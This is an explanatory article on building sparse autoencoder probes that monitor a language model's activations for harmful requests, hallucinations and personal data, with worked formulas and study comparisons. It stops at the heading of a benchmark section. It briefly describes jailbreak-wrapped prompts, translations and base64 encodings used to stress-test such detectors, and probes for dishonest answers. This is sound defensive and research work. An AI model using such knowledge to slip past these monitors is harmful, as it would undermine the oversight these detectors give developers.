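# Sparse autoencoder probes for detecting hallucination, harmful intent and personal data

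## Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. These numbers may differ between a request for a cake recipe and a request for a nerve agent, or between a date the model has learned and one it is making up. A probe is a small classifier that detects such differences. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe, a second network, the SAE, first converts the numbers into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero and many of the nonzero entries seem to track a recognisable concept. The classifier then works from that list.

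Researchers have tried using SAE probes to detect harmful requests, invented facts and personal data such as home addresses. In an early trial at the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used them to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like findings a colleague shares briefly at a lab meeting.

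### One token's path through a model

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and follow the last token, "is". The model looks up a stored vector for it, the embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe two moves in each transformer layer. An attention block gathers information from the current and earlier tokens (here, presumably, from "capital" and "Australia") and adds it to the vector. A feed-forward block, two matrices with a non-linear function between them, then processes the sum and adds a result of its own:

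h(after layer l) = h(after layer l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. "Canberra" should have one of the highest scores.

This running vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps what each layer adds unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), is of ordinary size, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. An activation, written h, is the vector for one token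 at one layer.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "capital" contains no information about Australia. Only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt. Many probes therefore use that activation, though others combine activations from several tokens.

### Concepts as directions

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts as directions in this space, and that an activation lies further along a concept's direction when the concept is more strongly present. Early evidence came from a 2013 finding, described in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". This suggests that a single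 direction represents gender.

Most of the arithmetic inside a network is linear, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that directions are the natural format for its concepts and that other formats tend to be inefficient. Some people also point to the additive residual stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* rejects that second argument because a vector added at one layer changes what all the later layers compute, in non-linear ways. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that concepts are stored as directions, and methods that assume they are must be justified by their results.

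The evidence that models represent concepts as directions is fairly good. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for truthfulness, hallucination and refusal in mid-sized open models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes a 2023 experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction" that separated true from false statements across many topics. There are exceptions, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. This is less of a problem for a yes-or-no detector, because a straight line can still separate one point on a circle from the rest.

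The same survey by Lee and colleagues describes a more instructive case, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99%. The model did contain the information, but in terms of current player and opponent rather than black and white. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation only makes sense for a particular model, place in the network, definition of the concept and dataset. This also applies to detectors, since a probe for "harmful" detects whatever the people who labelled its training data considered harmful.

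The linear probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds them up, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction w. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. For example, it turns 2 into 0.88 and −2 into 0.12. To train the probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. This method is called logistic regression. A probe for Gaperon has 4,097 numbers to learn. Since the model computes h anyway, running the probe adds almost no computation.

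### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit the extra concepts in by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. As a result, when one concept is active, others look slightly active too, which is called interference.

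Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks, including one that had to store five features (the usual word for concepts in this literature) in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely present, it represented more features than it had dimensions. If five arrows are spread evenly like the spokes of a pentagon, an activation of strength 1 along one arrow reads as 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along each of the other two. Setting negative readings to zero removes the interference on those other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading first also removes it from the neighbours, but weakens the true signal to 0.69. This works well while features are rare, because two of them seldom appear together.

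Researchers disagree about whether large models really work this way. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its best-known examples of superposition. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

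Both findings concern neurons, the units inside the feed-forward blocks. They weaken the claim that a network can't be interpreted without first separating its activations into features, but they weaken it less for the residual stream, where most SAE probes operate. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and dozens of blocks write to the same stream. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, their outputs could not all be at right angles to each other in the stream.

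### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to recover the crowded directions from the activations alone, with no labels. It has two halves:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix W_enc, adds a list of offsets b_enc, and applies a function σ (not the linear probe's sigmoid) that sets most of the results to zero. The output z is a long list of numbers called latents, or "features" in many papers. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each active latent. Its output ĥ never matches h exactly, and the difference is the reconstruction error. With 4,096 input numbers and 65,536 latents, the encoder matrix alone has about 268 million weights, compared with 4,097 parameters in the linear probe.

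Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (penalty on active latents)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second pushes latents towards zero, and the constant λ sets the strength of that push. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high λ leaves few active latents but loses information, while a low λ reconstructs the activation well but uses so many latents that they become harder to interpret. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

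SAEs differ mainly in the choice of σ:

- A ReLU unit keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, and its usual penalty on the total size of the latents also shrinks the ones that ought to stay large.
- A TopK unit keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, so *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B, needs no penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone.
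- A JumpReLU unit passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero, which let Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalise the number of active latents directly and avoid the shrinkage.

The choice of activation function can affect a detector. With TopK, whether a latent is active depends on how strong all the others are. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes training a TopK SAE on GPT-4o activations, then replacing TopK with JumpReLU for probing so that each latent could be computed independently.

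In the best-known demonstration, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model at the time. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

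To find out what a latent tracks, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active. One latent's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on other landmarks. Other latents responded to deception, security flaws in code, or dangerous content such as bioweapons. Templeton and colleagues could check that a concept was present when its latent was strongly active. They had more trouble measuring how reliably the latent becomes active when the concept is present, and a detector needs to be reliable in both ways.

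### What an SAE probe is supposed to gain

An SAE probe is again a logistic regression, with z in place of h:

p = sigmoid(v·z + c)

Here v holds one weight for each latent, and c is a constant. An SAE computes z only from h, so z cannot contain any information that h lacks. Without σ, the formula would reduce to an ordinary linear probe, because a weighted sum of weighted sums of h is itself a weighted sum of h. Any advantage an SAE probe has over a linear probe must therefore come from σ setting some latents to zero, and from a set of latents that makes the right answer easier to find.

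A classifier trained on sparse autoencoder latents might need only a few examples if one latent already represents "instructions for growing a pathogen", because it only has to learn that this latent matters. An ordinary probe has to find a direction in 4,096 dimensions, where many wrong directions fit a small training set equally well. A classifier built on the concept itself might also keep working when the wording or the language changes. People could inspect it by listing the latents with large weights and reading what each one responds to.

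Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the first two parts of this as a hypothesis in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* If latents are a better starting point, SAE probes should do best under hard conditions: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The results mostly contradicted this prediction.

### Three kinds of target

Harmful intent is a property of the user's request. In the bioweapons study by Bricken and colleagues, each prompt has one label, harmful or harmless, and the detector can classify the prompt before the model responds. The detector has to distinguish harmful intent from topic, because a biology student asking about recovery from pneumonia uses much of the same vocabulary as someone who intends harm.

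Whether an answer is a hallucination depends on how it compares with the facts or with a document the model was supposed to follow. Nothing in the wording of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shows that it is false, so a detector has to rely on traces in the activations of what the model has learned or of its uncertainty. A latent for deception may not help much. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies is different from lying, and a model can be wrong without doing either.

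Personal data appears in particular tokens, so each token needs its own label. In "Send it to Maria Lopez, 14 Alder Street", the detector should mark only the name and the address, so that software can black out just those words. Early tokens are harder to label because the model's attention doesn't cover later ones. At "14", the model has not yet processed "Alder Street", and the number could still be the start of a price or a date.

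### Measuring a detector

Suppose a probe scores nine prompts. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. An operator who flags everything above 0.5 catches three of the four harmful prompts, so recall, the share of true cases that the detector flags, is 75%. The operator also flags one of the five harmless prompts, so the false-positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%.

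AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. The nine prompts make 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, and the harmful one scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

A probe with an AUC as high as 0.90 may be useless in practice. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a false-positive rate of 20% means about 200 false alarms for each harmful request. Anyone running a detector on real traffic therefore needs to know its recall at a very low false-positive rate, which can differ between probes with the same AUC.

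All these figures also depend on where the test examples come from. A probe may score well because of a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. If every harmless training prompt ended in "thanks", a probe could learn to detect that word instead of harmful intent, and test prompts from the same source would not reveal the problem. Out-of-distribution tests use data from a different source or in a different format. Bricken and colleagues translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and encoded some in base64, a scheme that writes data as strings of letters and digits. For some of their tests, Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language of the examples or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

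## How to build an SAE probe

To build an SAE probe, a developer collects labelled texts, chooses a model and a layer, finds or trains an SAE for that layer, and reduces each text to one list of latents. The developer then keeps the most useful latents, trains a classifier on them and sets the score at which the classifier flags a text.

Choices at each step can change the result, and researchers have rarely varied them one at a time. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found that SAE probes beat probes on raw activations, while Kantamneni and colleagues found that they usually did worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that the two studies combined tokens, selected latents and trained classifiers differently, and used different baselines, so their results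 need not conflict. It calls for experiments that fix the model, layer, data and tuning effort and vary the other choices. For now, much of the practical advice rests on one or two studies per choice.

### Labelled texts

Developers usually have plenty of harmless text and very little of what they want to catch. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that when positives are very scarce, keeping all the negatives works better than discarding most of them to balance the classes. They trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positive examples, keeping all the negatives (1,750 in the spam task) raised the AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, there was almost no gain. The extra negatives also slightly lowered recall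 at a 1% false-positive rate on text-message spam, which the probes had not seen in training.

Training on such unequal classes needs a correction, because otherwise the classifier can achieve a low loss by labelling everything harmless. Tyagi and Heimersheim used a class-weighted loss, which multiplies each example's error by a factor that is larger for the rarer class. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, an error on a positive counts 175 times as much as an error on a negative.

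A language model can write additional positives. In the same study, doubling the positives with examples from GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Adding enough generated examples to multiply the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. Synthetic examples may be the only option for personal data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector for a Japanese technology company that had to be trained entirely on synthetic messages, because training on real ones would have exposed customers' details.

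The two classes should differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team, took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and had to standardise the formatting because it differed between the two. They also added hard examples of both kinds:

- The hard positives were harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's refusals.
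- The hard negatives contained a harmful request but asked for something innocuous, such as a count of the words in it.

They kept some jailbreaks and some innocuous tasks out of the training data and used them in the out-of-distribution test. For example, the request for a word count appeared in training, but a request to repeat the text in capitals appeared only in the test.

Labels can also mix up two properties of the model. A model may give a false answer because it is being dishonest or because it doesn't know the correct one. For their honesty task, Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore kept only questions that the model had answered correctly when it wasn't pressured to lie.

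### Model and layer

The probe can use activations from a different model than the one users talk to. Goodfire ran a smaller "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same messages and probed its activations. A sidecar requires an extra pass through a model, but developers can choose one that has good SAEs. The SAE has to match the probed model, since its latents have no meaning in another model.

The text can come from any source, including a model other than the one whose activations the probe reads. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) built RAGLens, which detects answers that go beyond or contradict the documents a model was given. They trained versions of it on the activations of several models and used them to check answers that other models had written.

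Most studies find that layers near the middle work best. Kantamneni and colleagues got the best results from layer 20 of the 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 16 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, though the margin in Llama was slim. Smith and colleagues also chose layer 20 for the chat version of the Gemma model. Gallifant and colleagues compared early, middle and late layers and found a slight advantage for the middle, which they attribute to a balance between syntax and meaning. Xiong and colleagues tested every depth of four models and found that the pattern depends on the task. Performance peaked around the middle for summaries and question answering, but varied only a little with depth for texts generated from structured data. A middle layer is a sensible place to start, and a developer who has SAEs for several layers can compare them on validation data.

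### Width, sparsity and training text

Training an SAE takes more compute than any other step, so most developers download one. Xiong and colleagues used public SAEs and trained their own only for models that had none. Public SAEs come in various widths (numbers of latents) and sparsity levels.

Width seems to matter little. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the whole range available for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, from about 16,000 latents to a million, and found almost no effect. A higher L0, meaning more active latents per token, gave better probes. In one comparison by Tyagi and Heimersheim, an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 408 also beat one with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259. This may be because a less sparse SAE loses less of the information the classifier needs, though its latents tend to be harder to interpret.

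Goodfire makes a different argument for a narrow SAE. Its SAE had 32,768 latents, eight times the dimension of the activation, while earlier work had mostly used a factor of 32. Goodfire expects wider SAEs to have more feature splitting, in which one concept is split into several narrower latents. A small training set may then activate only some of those latents, and the probe will miss the others when it is used. Goodfire offered this as a hypothesis for why its SAE probes did better than those in earlier studies, but did not report a test that isolated this effect.

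A probe can take the latents either before or after the function σ sets most of them to zero. For one small Llama model, Xiong and colleagues got better results from the values before σ on all three of their datasets. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 78% before σ and 76% after it on one dataset, and 69% and 56% on another. Some of the signal seems to lie in the weak values that σ removes, even though the advantage of SAE probes is supposed to come from σ.

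The text used to train the SAE also matters, because an SAE's latents represent whatever is common in that text. Bricken and colleagues found that two choices about this text made a significant difference.

The first is consistent chat formatting. Chat models learn from conversations in which tags mark whether the human or the assistant is speaking. The texts used to train the SAE and the classifier should include these tags if the model was trained with them, and omit them if it wasn't. Otherwise the SAE has to encode activations unlike those it learned from. Adding the tags to the classifier's data improved the probes based on latents, and Bricken and colleagues note that consistent tags also matter for probes on raw activations.

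The second is to oversample text from the domain of interest. An SAE trained on extra synthetic biology text gave better probes for bioweapons prompts on every test set except the one written by humans. This is a reason for caution, because the extra text and the test sets on which it helped were all synthetic. Goodfire similarly added Japanese web text to the SAE's English training data because many of the messages would be in Japanese.

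Smith and colleagues looked for the best way to adapt an SAE to chat. Their earlier SAEs for the chat version of Gemma had been trained on ordinary web text formatted as user prompts, and had never processed the model's own replies. Training new SAEs on real chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones both improved the probes, with no clear difference between the two. Smith and colleagues recommend fine-tuning an SAE trained on ordinary text, because it is easier. Resetting some latents before fine-tuning made no significant difference to the probes, and adding the probe's own training prompts to the data didn't either. The second result suggests that a little domain text late in training may not have the effect that Bricken and colleagues got by oversampling it from the start.

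### One token or the whole text

The SAE produces a list of latents for every token, but most detectors need one list per text. Personal data detectors are an exception because they can label each token directly. Goodfire's probe assigns each token to one of five classes: name, address, phone number, email or none.

The simplest approach is to use only the last token, whose activation can draw on everything before it. Kantamneni and colleagues did this in their main experiments. In a chat prompt, the marker that closes the user's turn is a better-defined choice. Smith and colleagues found that a probe using only this marker did nearly as well as one combining all the tokens, and they suggest that the model naturally gathers information there about whether a request is harmful.

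The alternative is pooling, which combines the values of each latent across all T tokens of a text. If z(t,k) is the value of latent k on token t, the common rules are:

- mean pooling: z̄(k) = (1/T) × Σ_t z(t,k)
- sum pooling: z̄(k) = Σ_t z(t,k)
- max pooling: z̄(k) = the highest z(t,k) on any token

If a latent has the values 0, 6, 2 and 0 on a four-token text, taking the last token's value gives 0, mean pooling gives 2, sum pooling gives 8 and max pooling gives 6.

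Max pooling suits signals that appear in one place, such as a single invented date in a long answer. A mean over 200 tokens would shrink that date's latent to a two-hundredth of its value, whereas the maximum keeps it whole. Max pooling can also make a rare signal easier to detect. Xiong and colleagues model a latent that is active on each token with a small probability p, independently of the other tokens. The chance that it is active at least once in T tokens is

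q = 1 − (1 − p)^T

A latent might be active on 0.1% of tokens in good answers and 0.3% in bad ones. That difference is almost useless on a single token, but over 200 tokens the latent would be active at least once in 18% of good answers and 45% of bad ones.

Longer texts help only up to a point. Xiong and colleagues prove that the information max pooling provides about the label grows in proportion to T, but only while T × p is far below 1, when most texts don't activate the latent at all. At 2,000 tokens, the latent activates in 86% of good answers and 99.8% of bad ones. The gap has shrunk from 27 percentage points to 13, so whether the latent activated is now weak evidence, and the probe has to rely on how strongly it activated. These percentages are only a guide because they assume that tokens are independent, whereas a text on a given topic tends to activate the same latents repeatedly.

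The same arithmetic creates a spurious correlation. Suppose a latent is unrelated to the label and fires on 0.1% of all tokens. Doubling the length of a text from 200 to 400 tokens raises the chance that the latent fires at least once from 18% to 33%. If the bad answers in the training data are longer, hundreds of irrelevant latents will seem to predict bad answers, and a probe can score well by measuring length.

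Even a probe that reads only the last token can pick up on text length. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that reached an AUC of about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks, seemingly because it tracked the length of the text. Goodfire notes that activations grow as the context gets longer, so it cut its texts into overlapping chunks of at most 128 tokens. A developer can also match the lengths of the two classes, or train a classifier on length alone to see how much of the probe's score it can reproduce.

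The evidence on which rule works best is mixed. Bricken and colleagues found that SAE probes needed max pooling to beat raw activations on their synthetic test sets, but that using the last token worked better on their human-written test set. They suspect that max pooling led to overfitting because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new kind of SAE, compared mean and max pooling on 35 classification tasks with texts of up to 128 tokens and found mean pooling slightly better.

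Two studies on tasks other than detection also found weaknesses in max pooling. *Latent Terms* (2026) used SAE latents to search documents and got slightly but consistently better results with sum pooling, probably because max pooling ignores repeated weaker activations. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared latents across languages, scripts and rewordings. Its measure was close to 1.0 in every condition with max pooling and varied erratically across layers with mean pooling, so the study used the last token instead.

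These rules are all fixed in advance. An attention-pooled probe learns from the data how much weight to give each token:

score = Σ_t a(t) × (v·h(t)), where a(t) = exp(q·h(t)) / Σ_s exp(q·h(s))

Here h(t) is the activation at token t. The learned vector v measures how strongly each token indicates the positive class, and a second learned vector q determines the token's weight, a(t). The weights add up to 1. If three tokens have v·h values of −1, 2 and −1, and q·h values of 0, 3 and 0, the weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05. The score is then 1.73, whereas a plain average would give 0. Kantamneni and colleagues used this probe on raw activations because it is a fairer baseline for max-pooled SAE probes than a last-token probe. It also works on latents, and Goodfire tried it on both.

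Attention pooling works less well on long texts. If the second token in the example appears among 1,000 tokens like the other two, its weight falls to 2% and the score to −0.94. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and that attention probes in particular raised too many false alarms. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so they changed the pooling instead, taking either the highest token score or the highest average over a ten-token window. They used raw activations, but a max-pooled SAE probe trained on short texts has a similar problem, because its latents are active far more often in long texts.

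### Choosing the latents

After pooling, each text is represented by tens of thousands of latent values. With only a few hundred labelled texts, a probe could use that many values to fit almost any labels, so most methods keep only k latents. There are three common ways to choose them, and all should use only the training texts, because choosing with the test texts would inflate the test score.

The simplest is the difference in class means:

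d(k) = | mean of z̄(k) over positive texts − mean of z̄(k) over negative texts |

The developer keeps the latents with the largest d(k), as Kantamneni and colleagues did. This rule can favor the wrong latents because latents have different scales. A latent that averages 52 on positives and 50 on negatives, and varies widely within both classes, has a difference of 2. One that averages 0.9 on positives and 0.1 on negatives has a difference of 0.8, although it may separate the classes much better. Dividing each difference by the latent's typical size corrects for this. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, Kantamneni and colleagues found that such a correction helps when k is below 32 and has little effect above that.

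Mutual information measures how much a latent's value reduces uncertainty about the label, in bits:

I(k) = Σ_b Σ_y p(b,y) × log₂[ p(b,y) / (p(b) × p(y)) ]

Here y is the label and b is a range of values of the latent. Xiong and colleagues divided each latent's values into 50 ranges, then kept the 1,000 latents with the highest scores. If the classes are equally common, scores run from 0 for an irrelevant latent to 1 bit for one that predicts the label perfectly. The latent that appears in 18% of good answers and 45% of bad ones scores about 0.06 bits if only its presence counts, so a detector would need many like it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also scores latents by presence alone, and keeps 1, 20 or 100 of them.

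Mutual information doesn't depend on scale, and it can detect relationships that a difference in means misses. If moderate values of a latent indicate harm but both zero and very high values are harmless, the two class means may be equal while the mutual information is well above zero. But mutual information takes more data to estimate. With 50 ranges and 100 texts, each range holds about two texts, and some latents will look informative by chance.

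Both rules score each latent on its own, so they may choose ten latents that all carry the same information. An L1 penalty avoids this by selecting latents while it trains the classifier. The developer finds the weights v and constant c that minimise

−(1/N) × Σ_i [ y(i) log p(i) + (1 − y(i)) log(1 − p(i)) ] + λ × Σ_k |v(k)|

The first part is the usual logistic regression loss over N texts, where p(i) is the predicted probability for text i and y(i) is its label, 1 or 0. The second part, the L1 penalty, penalizes the absolute size of every weight. A latent that adds little beyond the others gets a weight of exactly zero, because using it would lower the first part by less than it would raise the second. The more familiar L2 penalty penalizes squared weights, which makes the weights small but rarely zero. Bricken and colleagues used L1 for latents and L2 for raw activations.

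Smith and colleagues compared L1 selection with the difference in means. For L1 selection, they adjusted the penalty strength λ until about k latents remained, then trained a new classifier on those latents without the penalty, because it also shrinks the remaining weights. The two methods gave similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues combined them, first choosing k latents by the difference in means and then training a classifier on those latents with an L1 penalty.

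A larger k generally makes a probe more accurate but harder to read. A person can check 16 latents one by one, but not 1,000. On nearly all the datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues tested, accuracy rose with k, and the gains tapered off at around 500. They used 16 latents for probes that people could interpret and 128 for better performance. A large k also removes much of the reason for using an SAE. Xiong and colleagues found that latents and entries of the raw activation worked about equally well when the probe had many inputs, and that latents did better only as that number fell.

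Gallifant and colleagues kept every latent instead of selecting a subset. They summed each latent's activations over the text, then binarised the sum, setting it to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. This gives a compact record of which latents were noticeably active. In their tests on toxic text in five languages, this method reached higher peak scores than selecting 10 to 50 latents by their means, but its average score was lower and its scores varied more. Kantamneni and colleagues binarised 128 latents after max pooling, which made their probes worse. Because the two studies pooled and selected latents differently, these results don't settle whether binarising helps when a probe uses every latent.

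### The classifier

Logistic regression is the usual starting point. Suppose, in an invented example, that a bioweapons detector keeps three latents. The first tracks pathogens, the second methods of turning a substance into an aerosol, and the third homework questions. A prompt has pooled values of 4.0, 0 and 1.5. The trained weights are 0.8, 1.1 and −0.6, and the constant is −1.5. The weighted sum, called the logit, is

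(0.8 × 4.0) + (1.1 × 0) + (−0.6 × 1.5) − 1.5 = 3.2 + 0 − 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.8

and the sigmoid function turns 0.8 into a probability of 0.69. The sum also shows where the score came from. The pathogen latent added 3.2, the homework latent took away 0.9, and the aerosol latent was inactive and had no effect.

Logistic regression assumes that every additional unit of a latent counts the same. If the pathogen latent rose from 4 to 8, its contribution would double to 6.4, even if a value of 4 already made it certain that the prompt mentions a pathogen. A generalised additive model (GAM) removes this assumption by replacing each weight with a curve:

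logit = β + f₁(z̄(1)) + f₂(z̄(2)) + … + f_k(z̄(k))

The curve for the pathogen latent could rise steeply up to 2 and then stay flat. Each latent still contributes separately, so a person can plot and read the curves. RAGLens uses a GAM that builds each curve from up to 32 steps.

Unlike either of these models, decision trees can represent combinations, such as a pathogen and an aerosol together being much worse than either alone. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, for example whether the pathogen latent is above 0.1 and, if so, whether the aerosol latent is too. Bricken and colleagues found single trees less accurate than logistic regression but very easy to read. One of their small trees used three latents, which tracked dangerous pathogens, aerosols and ways of keeping a pathogen viable.

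Combining many trees improves accuracy but loses most of this readability. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and averages their predictions. Boosting trains the trees in sequence, each one correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost is the best-known version.

The best classifier differs between studies. Xiong and colleagues found that the GAM consistently beat logistic regression and outperformed XGBoost and a small neural network. They conclude that single latents often have non-linear effects, but that adding those effects up is good enough. Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, and got the best results from a random forest on SAE latents and from XGBoost on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared five methods on raw activations, including XGBoost, and found that logistic regression was most often the best.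 They used only logistic regression for their SAE probes, so their negative results don't show how a GAM or a random forest would have done on the same latents.

Trees and curves treat each input separately, which makes sense if each input tracks a concept. They may therefore suit latents better than raw activations, where a single entry usually means little because concepts correspond to directions that run across many entries.

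Tuning a classifier's settings, such as the penalty strength λ, requires examples that the classifier didn't train on. Kantamneni and colleagues chose how to hold out examples based on how many they had. With more than 128, they set aside 20% for validation. With 13 to 128, they divided the data into six parts and held out each part in turn, and with 4 to 12 they held out two examples at a time. With three or fewer, they could only choose the settings that best fitted the training examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their settings in advance for their main results, reasoning that someone with only a handful of positives can't spare any for validation.

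A developer can also give the classifier information from the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. Bricken and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression on this error and used its predicted probability as an extra input alongside the latents. This closed the gap in cases where the latents alone had done worse than raw activations. It also makes the detector harder to explain, because the extra input doesn't correspond to a concept.

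### The threshold

The developer has to decide how high the classifier's score must be to raise an alarm. There is no special reason to set the threshold at 0.5. If the classifier was trained with a class-weighted loss, a score of 0.69 doesn't mean that 69% of texts with that score are harmful, because the weights make the classifier score texts as if harmful texts were as common as harmless ones. Harmful texts are rare in real traffic, so the true share could be far lower.

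Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted sum of two error rates on validation data:

cost = A × false-positive rate + B × share of true cases missed

In the earlier example with four harmful and five harmless prompts, a threshold of 0.65 misses one harmful prompt and raises no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.25 misses none but flags two harmless prompts. If A and B are both 1, the weighted sum of the error rates is 0.25 for the higher threshold and 0.40 for the lower one, so the higher threshold is better. If misses count double, the sums are 0.50 and 0.40, so the lower threshold is better. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, because many legitimate programming and security requests resemble cyberattacks. Misses mattered more for Goodfire's detector, because a missed address would pass unfiltered into later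 processing.

A threshold chosen on one kind of text may be wrong for another, even if the probe still ranks the texts well. For example, longer prompts can raise every max-pooled latent, and so raise every score. Kramár and colleagues drew their validation and test prompts from different distributions so that the test would also show whether the threshold still worked on different text.

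## Testing whether the SAE step improves on a plain linear probe

Because an SAE computes its latents from the activation alone, they can't hold more information about a label than the activation does:

I(z; y) ≤ I(h; y)

where y is the label and I is mutual information, here taken over all the latents together. To see why, take any classifier that works on latents. A second classifier could receive the raw activation, run the SAE on it and then apply the first classifier, and it would always give the same answers. With unlimited data and a perfect learning method, the SAE would therefore add nothing.

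Real probes are trained on limited data with simple methods, so an SAE can still help. A linear probe divides activations with one flat boundary, while an SAE probe is in effect a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, so its boundary can bend. When data is scarce, restricting the probe to a few latents also leaves fewer wrong rules it could learn.

Choosing SAE latents also takes labelled data. With five positive and five negative texts, a latent with random values has a 2 in 252 chance of ranking one class entirely above the other, so about 130 of 16,384 such latents would separate the classes by chance. With ten texts of each class, the expected number falls to about 0.2. These figures are only a rough guide because real latents are zero on most texts.

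The SAE also loses part of the activation, and the label may depend on that part. Only experiments can show whether the SAE helps the probe more than this loss hurts it.

### A benchmark of 113 datasets

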